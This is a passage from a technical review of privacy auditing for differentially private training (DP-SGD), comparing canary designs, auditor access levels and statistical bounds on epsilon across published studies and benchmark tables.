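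K-fold selection raised Jagielski and colleagues' bounds by up to 40 percent because their original method was valid but inefficient. They had used half of their 1,000 models of each kind to choose a threshold, picking the one with the highest observed ratio of true to false positives. This tends to select extreme thresholds with few false positives, where the allowance for sampling error is largest.

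Dorseuil and colleagues point out that the drops in the table's other three audits overstate the bias because the valid methods are conservative. None of these methods failed in more than 0.42 percent of the simulated audits, although 5 percent was allowed. Tighter valid methods must therefore exist, and they would make the drops smaller, but nobody knows by how much because the true epsilon of these trained models is unknown.

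Modi and colleagues found larger losses in their own audits of DP-SGD, where a Bonferroni correction often left a negligible bound and a holdout split often loosened the result by a factor of 3 to 10. They still used uncorrected bounds for their main results. This was defensible because they were testing a modification of DP-SGD meant to reduce leakage, and inflated bounds make such a defence look worse. The same inflation would favour an auditor trying to show that a proof is tight or that a program is faulty.

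### When the bound is above the claim

A regulator or developer will usually read a lower bound above the claimed epsilon as a violation. At 95 percent confidence, an audit of a correct program should falsely report a violation at most one time in 20. The simulations suggest that an uncorrected threshold could raise that rate to as much as one in five.

That rate applies when the attack is optimal and the true epsilon equals the claim. If the true epsilon is far below the claim, an inflated bound will rarely reach the claim. False alarms are therefore mainly a problem for tight audits, which are also the ones that can detect small errors in the noise. Threshold selection could plausibly explain a bound slightly above the claim after thousands of trials, but not one ten times the claim.

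A developer who gets a suspicious result can keep the threshold that produced it, train a new set of models with fresh seeds, and calculate the bound from the new runs alone. The second bound has its full stated confidence because the first audit was used only to choose the threshold. The developer can therefore use the uncorrected maximum over thresholds as a screening test and run a second audit only when the first result is suspicious.

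A regulator who may impose a penalty has more reason to require a valid method from the start and to specify it before anyone sees the scores. More real violations will then go undetected, because a corrected bound needs a stronger attack or more trials to exceed the claimed epsilon. Even valid bounds will produce some false alarms if the regulator audits many programs. Among 100 correct programs, audits at 95 percent confidence could wrongly flag five on average, while audits at 99.9 percent would wrongly flag at most one in 1,000 on average.

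## Which inserted record and which access to training give the strongest audit?

How high the lower bound on epsilon can go depends mostly on the canary, which is the example or gradient the auditor inserts, and on how much of the training the auditor sees. The strongest audits of DP-SGD insert a gradient directly and look at every update, and they recover most of the theoretical epsilon. Audits that insert a training example usually recover less, although researchers have gradually found better examples to insert.

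*Beyond Membership* (2025) credits Jayaraman and Evans (2019) with the first measurements of how much models trained with DP-SGD leak in practice. They found a large gap between this leakage and the privacy guarantee. But they tried to detect ordinary training records, while the guarantee covers the worst possible record. Jagielski and colleagues therefore borrowed from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants records in the training data to change how the model behaves.

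### Why an ordinary backdoor fails

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a fixed pattern to some training images and mislabels them, so that the trained model misclassifies any image with the pattern. Jagielski and colleagues used a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner, but it made a poor canary. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the lower bound on epsilon never exceeded 0.11, even when they clipped the gradients but added no noise, which makes the theoretical epsilon infinite.

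Logistic regression, which predicts a class from a weighted sum w·x + b of the inputs, shows what goes wrong. For a poisoned record $x_p$ with label $y_p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w \ell = \ell'(w\cdot x_p + b,\ y_p)\; x_p .$$

The factor ℓ′ is a number that grows with the model's error on the record. Most poisoning attacks try to make it large, because doubling it halves the number of poisoned records they need. Clipping removes this advantage because it shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, however wrong the prediction was. Clipping keeps the gradient's direction, which is the direction of $x_p$. Most of a backdoored picture of a shirt is unchanged, so its clipped gradient points mostly in the same direction as the gradients of other shirts.

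Jagielski and colleagues' own attack, ClipBKD, chooses the direction instead. In logistic regression, the overlap between the canary's gradient and another record's, which acts as extra noise, is proportional to $x_p \cdot x$, so they looked for the $x_p$ that makes $x_p \cdot x$ vary least over the dataset:

```
find the perpendicular directions of the data, ordered by spread   (SVD)
x_p   = direction with the least spread, scaled to a typical record's length
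y_p   = class that a pretrained model finds least likely for x_p
insert k copies of (x_p, y_p)
score = how far the output moves toward y_p between an all-zero input and x_p
```

Ordinary records hardly push the model along this direction, so even a short push stands out. The canary's label makes its gradient as long as possible. Subtracting the output for an all-zero input removes the effect of b, which shifts every prediction. Because ℓ′ never exceeds 1 in size, the variation in $x_p \cdot x$ limits the variation in the gradient overlap at every step, whatever the weights are, so the auditor can fix the canary before training.

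### Several copies of one canary

A single record may move the model too little for an affordable number of trials to detect, so Jagielski and colleagues inserted up to eight copies. If two datasets differ by k records, applying the definition of differential privacy k times gives

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

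Because of this group privacy property, the auditor has to divide the logarithm of the ratio by k. The δ also grows. At an epsilon of 1, eight copies multiply δ by about 1,700, so a δ of 10⁻⁵ becomes 0.017.

Inserting several copies of the record strengthens the audit when epsilon is small. Suppose one copy moves the score by 0.27 standard deviations, which corresponds to an epsilon of 1 at a δ of 10⁻⁵. With 500 trials of each kind and a cut-off at the midpoint, the direct formula gives a lower bound of about 0.04 at 95 percent confidence. If eight copies move the score eight times as far, the logarithm in the formula rises to about 1.5, and dividing it by eight gives a lower bound of 0.19. At a large epsilon, one copy is already easy to detect, so dividing by the number of copies only weakens the bound.

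Lu and colleagues chose eight copies for theoretical epsilons up to 2, two copies for larger values up to 8, and one copy at 16 and 50. But with DP-SGD, they needed four or eight copies to cause any detectable change, even at high epsilons.

### Within a factor of ten

Jagielski and colleagues audited logistic regression and small two-layer networks. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, a network with a theoretical epsilon of 4 gave a lower bound of 0.46 with ClipBKD and 0.04 with ordinary membership inference. On Fashion-MNIST, ClipBKD beat the white-square backdoor by a factor of 3.8 on average. Most of the bounds came within a factor of about 12 of the theoretical epsilon, and the closest within 6.6. (Each is the best of four results, for one, two, four and eight copies, so the stated 99 percent confidence is really at least 96 percent.)

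Part of the remaining gap came from the network's random starting parameters, which the proof does not take into account. This variation makes the canary's effect harder to detect, just as added noise does. The guarantee holds for any fixed starting point, so the auditor may use the same one in every run. On Fashion-MNIST, at a theoretical epsilon of 8 and a clipping norm of 1, doing so raised the lower bound from 0.25 to 1.85. With fixed starting points, all the lower bounds were smaller than the theoretical epsilon by a factor of 4.2 to 7.7.

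The clipping norm also affected the bound, although it doesn't appear in the privacy accounting. With the usual random starting parameters and the same theoretical epsilon of 8, the bound was 0.07 at a clipping norm of 0.5 and 0.53 at a norm of 2. DP-SGD scales its noise with the clipping norm, so the canary's effect stays the same relative to the noise. But a smaller norm shrinks both relative to the spread of the starting parameters, which probably explains why the bound was smaller at 0.5. When every run started from the same parameters, the norm made little difference.

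### Six adversaries

The factor of ten could have meant that the proof was loose or that ClipBKD was weak. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr and colleagues investigated this by giving the auditor one more power at a time until it had every power the proof allows. They show the MNIST results at a theoretical epsilon of 2 in a bar chart without printed values, so the table's last column gives only the direction of each change.

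| Adversary | What the crafter chooses | What the distinguisher uses | Lower bound on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | a random record | loss of the finished model | not significantly above chance |
| Static poison | one crafted record | loss of the finished model | higher |
| Intermediate poison | one crafted record | losses after every step | slightly higher |
| Adaptive poison | a new crafted record at every step | losses after every step | higher |
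| Gradient | a gradient | every update | higher |
| Dataset | a gradient and all the other data | every update | close to 2 |

Nasr and colleagues crafted the static canary by training "shadow" models on similar data, then repeatedly changing a random record to raise its average loss on those models. A model that has not trained on such a record should get it badly wrong, so training on it makes a visible difference. The resulting lower bound was still only about a tenth of the theoretical epsilon.

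Access to the intermediate models added surprisingly little, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that the finished model leaks almost as much as all the updates together. That conclusion fits the score they used, because the average or largest loss on one record captures little of what the updates contain.

The adaptive adversary makes better use of this access. It picks a query record and leaves it out of the training data. At every step, it crafts a different record so that one update on it lowers the query's loss as much as possible. On the Purchase records, at a theoretical epsilon of 2, this raised the lower bound from 0.25 to 0.37. The proof still applies when the inserted record changes, because it analyses each step separately.

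For the gradient adversary, Nasr and colleagues inserted a gradient directly instead of a record. They chose an even number of parameters that barely moved in the early updates, then inserted a gradient that pushed half of them up and half down by equal amounts, with a total length of exactly C. The distinguisher checks each update for this watermark and multiplies the likelihoods across steps. This attack is realistic in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending in gradients and a malicious device can send any gradient.

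The other records still disturb the watermark, so the dataset adversary fills the dataset with records that produce almost no gradient. These are random inputs labelled with the untrained network's own predictions. The adversary also sets the learning rate to zero so that noise doesn't change the parameters and the labels keep matching the predictions. Nobody would train a model this way, but the privacy guarantee covers every learning rate and dataset. At a theoretical epsilon of 4, this attack gave a lower bound of 3.6.

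Only this attack reached the upper bound, both because it removed the other gradients and because it had more trials. Nasr and colleagues ran the dataset attack a million times and the other attacks 1,000 times each. If a full training run behaves like a Gaussian mechanism with an epsilon of 2 at a δ of 10⁻⁵, even a perfect test with a well-chosen cut-off would typically give a direct lower bound of only about 0.5 from 1,000 trials of each kind. The five weaker attacks therefore had almost no chance of showing an epsilon near 2, and the 0.37 on the Purchase records is not far below the 0.5 that a perfect test would typically give.

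Nasr and colleagues tried four noise levels in each experiment and kept the one with "the best practical epsilon", so luck may also have raised their bounds. The bar chart is therefore a more reliable guide to the order of the adversaries than to the size of the gaps between them. Nasr and colleagues are inconsistent about the last step. They write that removing the other records' influence tightened the bound "significantly", but in their conclusion they call the pathological dataset "only marginally more effective" than a real one.

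### One coordinate, every update

*Tight Auditing* (Nasr et al.) examines whether the proof is tight only for such contrived datasets. It reports that the 2021 attacks, even with gradient canaries, gave a lower bound below 1 on CIFAR-10 at a theoretical epsilon of 8. The paper's new audit keeps the real dataset and gradient canaries but treats each update, instead of each training run, as a trial.

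The canary gradient is zero everywhere except at one randomly chosen parameter, where it equals the clipping norm C. An ordinary gradient spreads its length over the whole network. Suppose a network has a million parameters and every other gradient has length C, spread evenly with random signs. Each record then contributes C/1,000 at the canary's parameter, and a batch of 4,096 records typically adds up to about 0.06C. The added noise at that parameter has a standard deviation of σC, so at normal noise levels the other records hardly matter, and a real dataset behaves almost like an empty one.

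Nasr and colleagues compared the one-coordinate canary with a gradient that has the same value at every parameter and with a random Gaussian gradient, both scaled to length C. The one-coordinate canary gave slightly better bounds. Choosing a new parameter at every step instead of keeping the same one made little difference.

Each step yields two dot-product scores, one from a noised sum with the canary and one from a sum without it. With a one-coordinate canary, each score is a single number read from the sum. The audit takes about as much computation as two ordinary training runs, while earlier audits needed thousands of runs. Nasr and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, an image classifier, for 2,500 steps and so got 2,500 scores of each kind in a single pass.

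These scores measure the privacy of one step, so the auditor has to extend the result to the whole run:

1. Count the errors over all steps and compute a lower bound for a single step.
2. Find the noise level at which a Gaussian step would have exactly this bound.
3. Give that noise level to a privacy accountant, along with the real number of steps and the sampling probability, and report the epsilon it returns.

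For example, suppose σ is 3 and the canary is in every batch. The two bell curves are then a third of a standard deviation apart. With 2,500 scores of each kind and a cut-off at the midpoint, the auditor can typically conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the curves are at least 0.23 standard deviations apart, the distance that a σ of 4.3 would produce. The accountant then composes 2,500 steps as if the program had added about 40 percent more noise than it did. A modest allowance for sampling error in one step can therefore lower the bound for the whole run considerably.

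The Wide ResNet reached 79 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a theoretical epsilon of 8. Nasr and colleagues report these lower bounds at a δ of 10⁻⁵, before any correction for choosing the threshold on the same scores:

| Theoretical epsilon | Trade-off curve, Clopper–Pearson | Trade-off curve, Bayesian | Direct formula, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.73 | 1.37 |
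| 8 | 5.80 | 7.09 | 3.63 |
| 16 | 11.14 | 13.95 | 5.25 |

At a theoretical epsilon of 8, assuming a trade-off curve raises the Clopper–Pearson bound from 3.63 to 5.80. The Bayesian interval raises it further, to 7.09, but gives a weaker kind of confidence. All three columns use the same canary and the same access to training, so the differences come only from the statistical methods.

The agreement with theory is partly to be expected. Nasr and colleagues argued in 2021 that because DP-SGD adds independent noise of the same size to every coordinate, a canary that affects only one coordinate reduces the problem to detecting a shift in a single noisy number. The privacy analysis of that problem is exact, and so is its composition over many steps, apart from small conversion losses. The audit confirms that the program behaves as this analysis assumes and that real data do little to hide the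 canary.

The per-step audit does not attack a complete training run. The accountant computes the final epsilon, so the audit can miss an error in the accountant or in the sampling code. Annamalai and colleagues criticize audits of this kind more broadly. They want an audit to be efficient, tight and end-to-end, meaning that it tests the program as people will run it. The per-step method is efficient and tight, but it needs "aggressive modifications" to the training code.

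### When the canary has to be a real input

Most people who contribute data supply a photograph or a sentence, not a gradient, so an audit with input canaries is closer to their situation. The auditor may still see every update, but the network now determines the canary's gradient. This can weaken the audit in two ways. The gradient may overlap with those of other records, and it may be shorter than C, since clipping shortens long gradients but never lengthens short ones. If its length is $\ell$, the dot-product scores with and without the canary are only

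$$\frac{\ell}{\sigma C}$$

standard deviations apart. A gradient of half the permitted length is as hard to detect as a full-length one under twice the noise.

Nasr and colleagues compared four kinds of input canary on the Wide ResNet:

- a mislabelled example, which is a test image with a random wrong label;
- a blank image, with every value set to zero;
- an adversarial example, which is a test image with small changes that mislead the model;
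- a crafted example, whose gradient is as close as possible to perpendicular to the average gradient of the data.

The crafted example gave significantly tighter bounds than the other three. To make one, the auditor starts from an ordinary image and changes its pixels step by step to reduce the overlap between its gradient and the average gradient. The auditor may not use the gradients of the real batch, because the privacy guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who sees them without noise. Nasr and colleagues therefore estimated the average from other images of the same kind. With these crafted examples, they obtained tight bounds on the Wide ResNet for theoretical epsilons below 10.

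The crafting method uses the model's current parameters, so it suits an auditor who sees every update. Nasr and colleagues found no simple way to extend it, or the adversarial examples, to an auditor who inserts one record before training and sees only the finished model. For that auditor, they used blank and mislabelled images. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) describes flipped labels as one of the most successful choices in earlier audits.

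These simple canaries are much better than the white-square backdoor. Nasr and colleagues clipped gradients but added no noise, then trained 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without. The losses on the canary separated the two groups well enough to give a lower bound on epsilon of 41.0, out of a possible 44.0, at a clipping norm of 10, and 23.4 at a norm of 0.1. Bounds this large come from extending a bell curve far beyond the data, which is hard to justify without Gaussian noise. But the results leave little doubt that clipping alone does not hide a record, and Jagielski and colleagues found the same with ClipBKD.

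An auditor can also optimize the canary before training begins. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computes how a small change to a canary would affect the audit at the end of training, then adjusts the canary to strengthen the audit. The search used a small network trained without differential privacy. The resulting canaries still clearly outperformed ones sampled from the training set on larger Wide ResNets, whether those were trained privately from scratch or only during fine-tuning. An auditor can therefore run the compute-heavy search once on a small model and reuse the canaries on larger ones.

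### Early steps leak more

With input canaries, Nasr and colleagues used only the first 250 of the 2,500 steps, because these gave a higher bound than the full run. An adversary who sees all the updates can ignore the later ones, so the full run must leak at least as much privacy as its first few hundred steps, although they describe it as leaking less. The bound drops over the full run because the method pools the scores from all steps and assumes that each step leaks equally, so adding weak later steps lowers the estimate for every step.

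Nasr and colleagues leave open why the early steps leak more than the later ones. The canary's gradient may shrink as the model learns. The crafted canaries start from correctly labelled images, and a model that has learned to classify such images has little error left to correct. The results on random data fit this explanation. When Nasr and colleagues replaced CIFAR-10 with random pixels and random labels, where there is nothing general to learn, the early steps no longer leaked more than the later ones.

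If later steps leak less, treating all 2,500 steps like the first 250 overstates how much a full run leaks about this canary. The result can still be a fair estimate of DP-SGD's worst case, because a gradient canary would keep its full length throughout. An auditor who wants to know how exposed a real example is should be more cautious with the result. An auditor also cannot keep shortening the window to raise the bound, because with fewer than 100 steps there were too few scores and the bounds became very loose.

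### Does leakage depend on the dataset?

Lu and colleagues concluded from their audits that the achievable level of privacy depends on the dataset. ClipBKD needs a direction in which the data vary little, and they found that its influence on the model was strongly related to how unevenly the data varied across directions. Most of this evidence came from logistic regression and other simple models, but the data also affected the results with DP-SGD. On Fashion-MNIST, at a theoretical epsilon of 50, their lower bound was about 0.7 with pixel values from 0 to 255 and about 0.4 after they rescaled the pixels to a narrower range.

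Nasr and colleagues replied in *Tight Auditing* that their results directly contradict this claim and that Lu and colleagues' results mostly reflected weak attacks. With gradient canaries and a theoretical epsilon of 8, the Bayesian bounds were 7.09 for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, 7.12 for a smaller network on the same images, 6.94 on the Purchase records and 7.12 on random pixels with random labels. The random data gave about the same bound as the real data, which suggests that the dataset matters little in this setting.

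But Nasr and colleagues' results with input canaries support part of Lu and colleagues' claim. The bounds were almost tight for the Wide ResNet regardless of the dataset, but much looser for the smaller network. Nasr and colleagues conclude that when the adversary can insert only inputs, leakage depends on the architecture, the data and how far training has progressed. With gradient canaries, a 40-layer Wide ResNet leaked slightly more than a 16-layer one, although older methods of computing the bound suggested the opposite.

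The two groups are mostly answering different questions. The true epsilon of DP-SGD is a maximum over all datasets, so it doesn't depend on any particular one, and an audit with a gradient canary comes close to that maximum on almost any data. Lu and colleagues seem to be right about a different quantity, which is how much a real record leaks from a particular dataset. A developer looking for errors in the noise should therefore use gradient canaries. But these canaries are gradients nobody could have submitted, so the ease of detecting them reveals little about how exposed the people in a hospital's records are.

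### Filtering out the canary

A good input canary is unusual, which also makes it easy to remove. Modi and colleagues add a filter to DP-SGD that gives each record an outlier score during training and drops records with extreme scores. Each score depends on the other records only through the privately trained model, so they can prove that the theoretical epsilon stays the same. Suppose the filter drops the ten most unusual records. If an auditor adds an even stranger canary, the filter drops the canary and keeps one record it would otherwise have dropped. The two filtered datasets still differ by a single record, as the definition requires.

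The filter brought the lower bound close to zero for a broad set of published input canaries, with a negligible loss of accuracy. It also reduced the bounds for canaries that Modi and colleagues designed specifically to get past it. They suggest that either filtered training is more private than the theory can prove or auditors need better canaries. The audits cannot show which explanation is right. The filter also changes which records the model learns from, and Modi and colleagues found that it affected small minority groups more than large ones.

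They examine gradient canaries separately, as a possible weakness of the filter, but point out that the trainer often decides which attacks are possible. A company that computes all gradients itself and publishes no intermediate models rules out both gradient canaries and per-step scores. An outside attacker can then only insert an example and examine the finished model. Two audits from 2024 also work without the intermediate models, but each lets the auditor do something this attacker can't. Annamalai and De Cristofaro choose the model's starting parameters to make the canary easier to detect, while Cebere and colleagues insert a sequence of gradients designed to make the final model reveal as much as possible.

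## How much does the final model alone reveal?

An outside attacker usually sees only the finished model. Audits that assume this limited access have mostly found far less leakage than the proof allows, either because hiding the updates protects the training data or because nobody has found a strong enough attack.

### Why secrecy earns no credit in the proof

The accountant adds up what every update reveals, even if the trainer publishes only the final model. To establish a smaller epsilon for the final model alone, a proof would have to follow the canary's effect through all the later steps. That is difficult because the other records' gradients depend on parameters that the canary has already changed. As Cebere and colleagues explain, those gradients could carry the canary's effect forward, so the accountant can only use post-processing, the rule that the final model reveals no more than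 all the updates together.

Keeping the intermediate models secret could reduce the leak if the canary enters only the first of T steps and the other gradients don't depend on the parameters. The canary then shifts the sum of the updates by at most C, while the noise from all the steps has a standard deviation of σC√T. The distributions of the final model with and without the canary are therefore at most 1/(σ√T) standard deviations apart, so the leak approaches zero as training continues. Researchers call this privacy amplification by iteration.

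If the canary enters every step with the same gradient, its total shift is TC against the same noise, so the curves are √T/σ apart. This equals the μ that the accountant computes for an observer who sees every update. In this case, the sum of the updates contains all the evidence about the canary that the separate updates do. Hiding the separate updates can improve privacy only if the canary misses some steps or something during training reduces its effect.

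With a suitable learning rate, a gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two sets of parameters further apart, and if the loss is also strongly convex, the step brings them closer. *The Last Iterate Advantage* summarizes a series of proofs that, under assumptions of this kind, the final model's epsilon levels off at a constant as training continues, while the accountant's keeps growing. The proofs don't apply to deep networks, whose losses are not convex.

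### Losses that remember every step

For non-convex losses in general, releasing only the final model does not guarantee a smaller epsilon. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a loss function for which the standard epsilon is tight even when the intermediate models are hidden.

*The Last Iterate Advantage* gives another construction, which uses a regularizer, a term that depends on the parameters but not on the data, so DP-SGD doesn't clip it. At every step, the regularizer multiplies each parameter's value by a large constant v, moves the result to the next parameter, and resets the first parameter to zero. The canary's gradient affects only the first parameter. By the end of training, the parameters hold a noisy record of every step in which the canary took part, and an attacker can read this whole history from the final model. Later steps add more noise, but the multiplication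 makes it negligible. With v = 10, each entry has only about 0.5 percent more noise than the original update.

Cebere and colleagues asked how well a loss could preserve the effect of a canary that appears only in the first step. They reduced the model to one parameter and let the adversary design the gradients of all the other records. Those gradients push the parameter as hard as clipping allows, away from the midpoint between its expected positions with and without the canary. (The update rule as printed pushes it towards the midpoint, apparently because of a sign error.) If the first step leaves the parameter on the side expected with the canary, later steps tend to push it further that way.

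The outcome depended on the batch size B relative to the noise. The clipped gradients in a batch can sum to a norm of at most BC, while the noise has standard deviation σC. With σ between 1 and 8, a batch of 16 was enough for the lower bound after 25 steps to match the accountant's epsilon, so hiding the intermediate models gave no extra protection. With smaller batches and more noise, the bound fell over the first steps but then levelled off above zero. Real batches are much larger than 16, but the gradients of real records don't all point in the direction that best preserves one canary's trace. These results rule out a better guarantee that holds for every loss and dataset at such batch sizes, but they don't show how much the final model reveals when an ordinary network is trained.

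### The first gap

In *Tight Auditing*, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with an input canary and 1,000 without it, and scored each finished model by its loss on the canary. Their lower bound was about 1.6 at a theoretical epsilon of 8 on CIFAR-10, and they detected nothing on random data.

The gap is too large to be explained by too few trials. If the final model revealed everything the proof allows, a perfect attack with a Gaussian trade-off curve and a threshold fixed in advance would typically have given a bound of about 7 from that many models. Clipping doesn't explain the gap either. When Nasr and colleagues clipped gradients but added no noise, the same kind of score separated the two groups almost perfectly (described in the previous section). The finished model therefore carries a trace of the canary, but the noise hides it from this attack.

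### Choosing where training starts

The privacy proof holds for any starting parameters, so Jagielski and colleagues could raise their lower bounds on epsilon by starting every run from the same random parameters. Annamalai and De Cristofaro went further and looked for starting parameters that make the canary easier to detect.

They split each dataset in half and trained a network without privacy on the first half. For CIFAR-10, they first trained it on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with more classes. They then ran DP-SGD on the second half, starting from the pretrained parameters. The canary was a blank image and the score was its loss. They trained 100 models with the canary and 100 without it, and repeated the whole audit five times. The table compares the average bounds with those from a fixed random start:

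| Theoretical epsilon | MNIST, random start | MNIST, pretrained start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

A pretrained network already classifies ordinary images well, so their gradients are small, but it hasn't been trained on the blank image. On MNIST, five passes of pretraining cut the average clipped gradient norm in the first private step from 1.00 to 0.51. Using only 1,000 records also raised the lower bounds at an epsilon of 10, to 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. Raising the clipping norm to 10 weakened the audit, because the noise grew with the norm while the gradients did not.

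The comparison between starting points is more reliable than the individual values. With 100 models of each kind and a threshold fixed in advance, even a perfect attack on an algorithm with an epsilon of 10 would typically give a lower bound of only about 6.3. The 6.48 result is slightly higher, so luck or choosing the threshold on the same scores must have contributed. But both columns for each dataset used the same method, and a rise from 0.69 to 4.96 is far too large to come from the choice of threshold.

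The assumption about the starting point can hold in practice. Many developers download a public model and fine-tune it privately, so whoever published the model can choose the starting point. However, pretraining on half of the same dataset is a favourable case for the auditor.

A more restrictive assumption is that every record was in every batch. In the simple case above, hiding the updates made no difference when every step included the canary. The audit therefore shows that an input canary and an ordinary loss score can recover much of the theoretical epsilon when every batch contains every record. Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave open whether they could do so with random batches.

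They also audited a network in which only the last layer was trained privately, using the ClipBKD canary and 500 models of each kind. At a theoretical epsilon of 10, they report average bounds of 9.33 from a pretrained last layer and 9.19 from a random one in their results section, but 8.30 and 7.69 in their introduction. Both pairs are close to the theoretical value. Training only the last layer is a convex problem, so convexity alone did not protect the canary when it was in every batch.

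### Crafting the gradients in advance

Cebere and colleagues let the auditor insert a sequence of gradients instead of a record, all chosen before training begins. These gradients affect only one parameter, like the canary gradient in *Tight Auditing*. The score is that parameter's final value minus its initial value. Unlike the earlier per-step audit, this one tests complete training runs and uses no intermediate model. But the auditor still knows the starting parameters, the dataset and which records are in each batch.

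Each experiment used 5,000 models trained with σ = 4. When the auditor inserted the crafted gradient at all 250 steps, the bounds on two CIFAR-10 networks essentially matched the accountant's epsilon, while a mislabelled image scored by its loss gave much lower bounds. In networks with 62,000 and 11 million parameters, choosing a parameter at random worked well because ordinary records barely change any single one. In a network with only 68 parameters, trained on housing data, a random choice was not enough, and the auditor had to simulate the training and pick the parameter that changed least.

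Next, they inserted the gradient only every fifth or every 25th step and trained for longer to keep the total at about 250 insertions. The accountant's epsilon didn't change, because it doesn't count noise from steps without the canary. The audit's bound fell as the gaps grew, because that noise still accumulates in the final model. If the other gradients don't react to the canary, 250 insertions work out to an epsilon of about 24 when they fill every step, 8.6 when they come every fifth step, and 3.3 when they come every 25th, all at a δ of 10⁻⁵. The final model could leak as much as the accountant's epsilon allows only if the other records preserved the canary's effect, as in the one-parameter example.

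A real record could produce gradients like these in a network designed for the purpose. Cebere and colleagues cite Feng and Tramèr, who designed a network and starting parameters for which one chosen input produces gradients concentrated almost entirely in a single parameter throughout training. Someone who publishes a malicious pretrained model could therefore come close to this attack, but someone who only contributes a record to an ordinary network's training data probably could not.

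Cebere and colleagues report that hiding the random starting parameters from the auditor made no noticeable difference, because standard initialisation methods add only a little variance. This is hard to explain, since at their stated learning rate and batch size, 250 insertions move the chosen parameter by about 0.02. The standard Xavier method would give most weights in their smaller network a spread at least three times as large. If every run had its own unknown start, that spread should have hidden the signal. The result makes sense if all the runs shared one unknown start, since the choice of threshold could then account for it.

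### Querying a different image

A better score can strengthen an audit without giving the auditor more influence over training. Most final-model audits use the loss on the canary as the score, but the auditor may measure the loss on any input. In *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2024) inserted a blank image as the canary but measured the loss on a different image. They made this second image by adjusting the pixels of a blank one to maximize the difference in loss between models trained with and without the canary. To avoid fitting chance patterns, they used one set of models to make the image and another to compute the bound.

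On MNIST, with full batches and 512 models of each kind, the best version of this image raised the average bound from 4.39 to 4.91 at a theoretical epsilon of 10. The standard deviation over ten repetitions was just under 0.3, so the improvement looks real. At an epsilon of 1, the bound rose only from 0.21 to 0.23, much less than the variation between repetitions. The method needs the model's weights to compute how each pixel affects the loss. An attacker who can only send queries could still use a finished image if they had trained similar models of their own.

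### A prediction from linear losses

The simple calculation for crafted gradients also works for random batches. *The Last Iterate Advantage* proposes an epsilon for the final model that would be exact if every record's loss were linear. A linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, so the canary always pushes in one direction and the other records never react. Only the number of batches containing the canary matters, and with sampling probability q, this follows a binomial distribution. After rescaling so that C = 1, the attacker has to distinguish

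$$P = \mathrm{Binomial}(T, q) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 T) \quad\text{from}\quad Q = \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 T).$$

An accountant can compute the epsilon for this pair before training begins. If q = 1, the count is always T and the result is the standard epsilon. With sampling, epsilon is lower because the attacker sees the total but not which steps contributed to it.

No useful network has a linear loss, since such a loss has no minimum. The justification for assuming one is empirical, since known attacks work best when the canary's gradient stays constant and doesn't interact with other gradients, as in the formula. The table shows tests at several batch sizes on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and on the language model Gemma 2 fine-tuned on PersonaChat, a set of conversations.

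| Task | Batch size | Standard epsilon | Linear-loss epsilon | Empirical epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| PersonaChat | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| PersonaChat | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| PersonaChat | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The standard epsilon rises steeply as batches shrink, while the linear-loss value and the audits hardly change, and model quality was similar at every batch size. Developers use large batches partly because they give a lower standard epsilon, and these results suggest that much of this advantage disappears when the updates stay hidden. The linear-loss value is lower than the standard epsilon, but the best audits reach only about a third of it, so new attacks would have to be much stronger to match it.

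When the auditor replaced all other gradients with zeros and repeated the training 100,000 times in each case, the bound came close to the linear-loss epsilon except in very short runs. But on real data, gradient canaries did worse than malicious inputs scored by their loss, the reverse of what Cebere and colleagues found. The batches in the newer experiments were random and unknown to the auditor, which makes the canary's total effect less predictable, but this may not fully explain the difference.

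The linear-loss epsilon is an estimate, and the true epsilon can be higher. If the loss function stores the training history in the model, the true epsilon can be as high as the standard analysis allows. A simple quadratic regularizer can also push it slightly above the estimate. With three steps, q = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 2.222, but the true epsilon with the regularizer is at least 2.274. In the wider set of quadratic examples tested, the formula was too low by at most about 3 percent. A developer could reasonably use it to compare training settings, but shouldn't publish it as a proven epsilon.

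### Removing the records that audits use

Final-model audits with input canaries rely on extreme records. Modi and colleagues exploited this with the outlier filter described in the previous section. The filter leaves the theoretical epsilon unchanged. In the main experiments, it scored each image by the largest entry in its gradient and dropped the five highest-scoring images in every class after each pass through the data. Over 100 passes, it removed 8.3 percent of MNIST and 10 percent of CIFAR-10.

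Each audit used 200 models with the canary and 200 without it. At a theoretical epsilon of 10, three kinds of canary gave these bounds on small convolutional networks:

| Canary | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial image | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| ClipBKD | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

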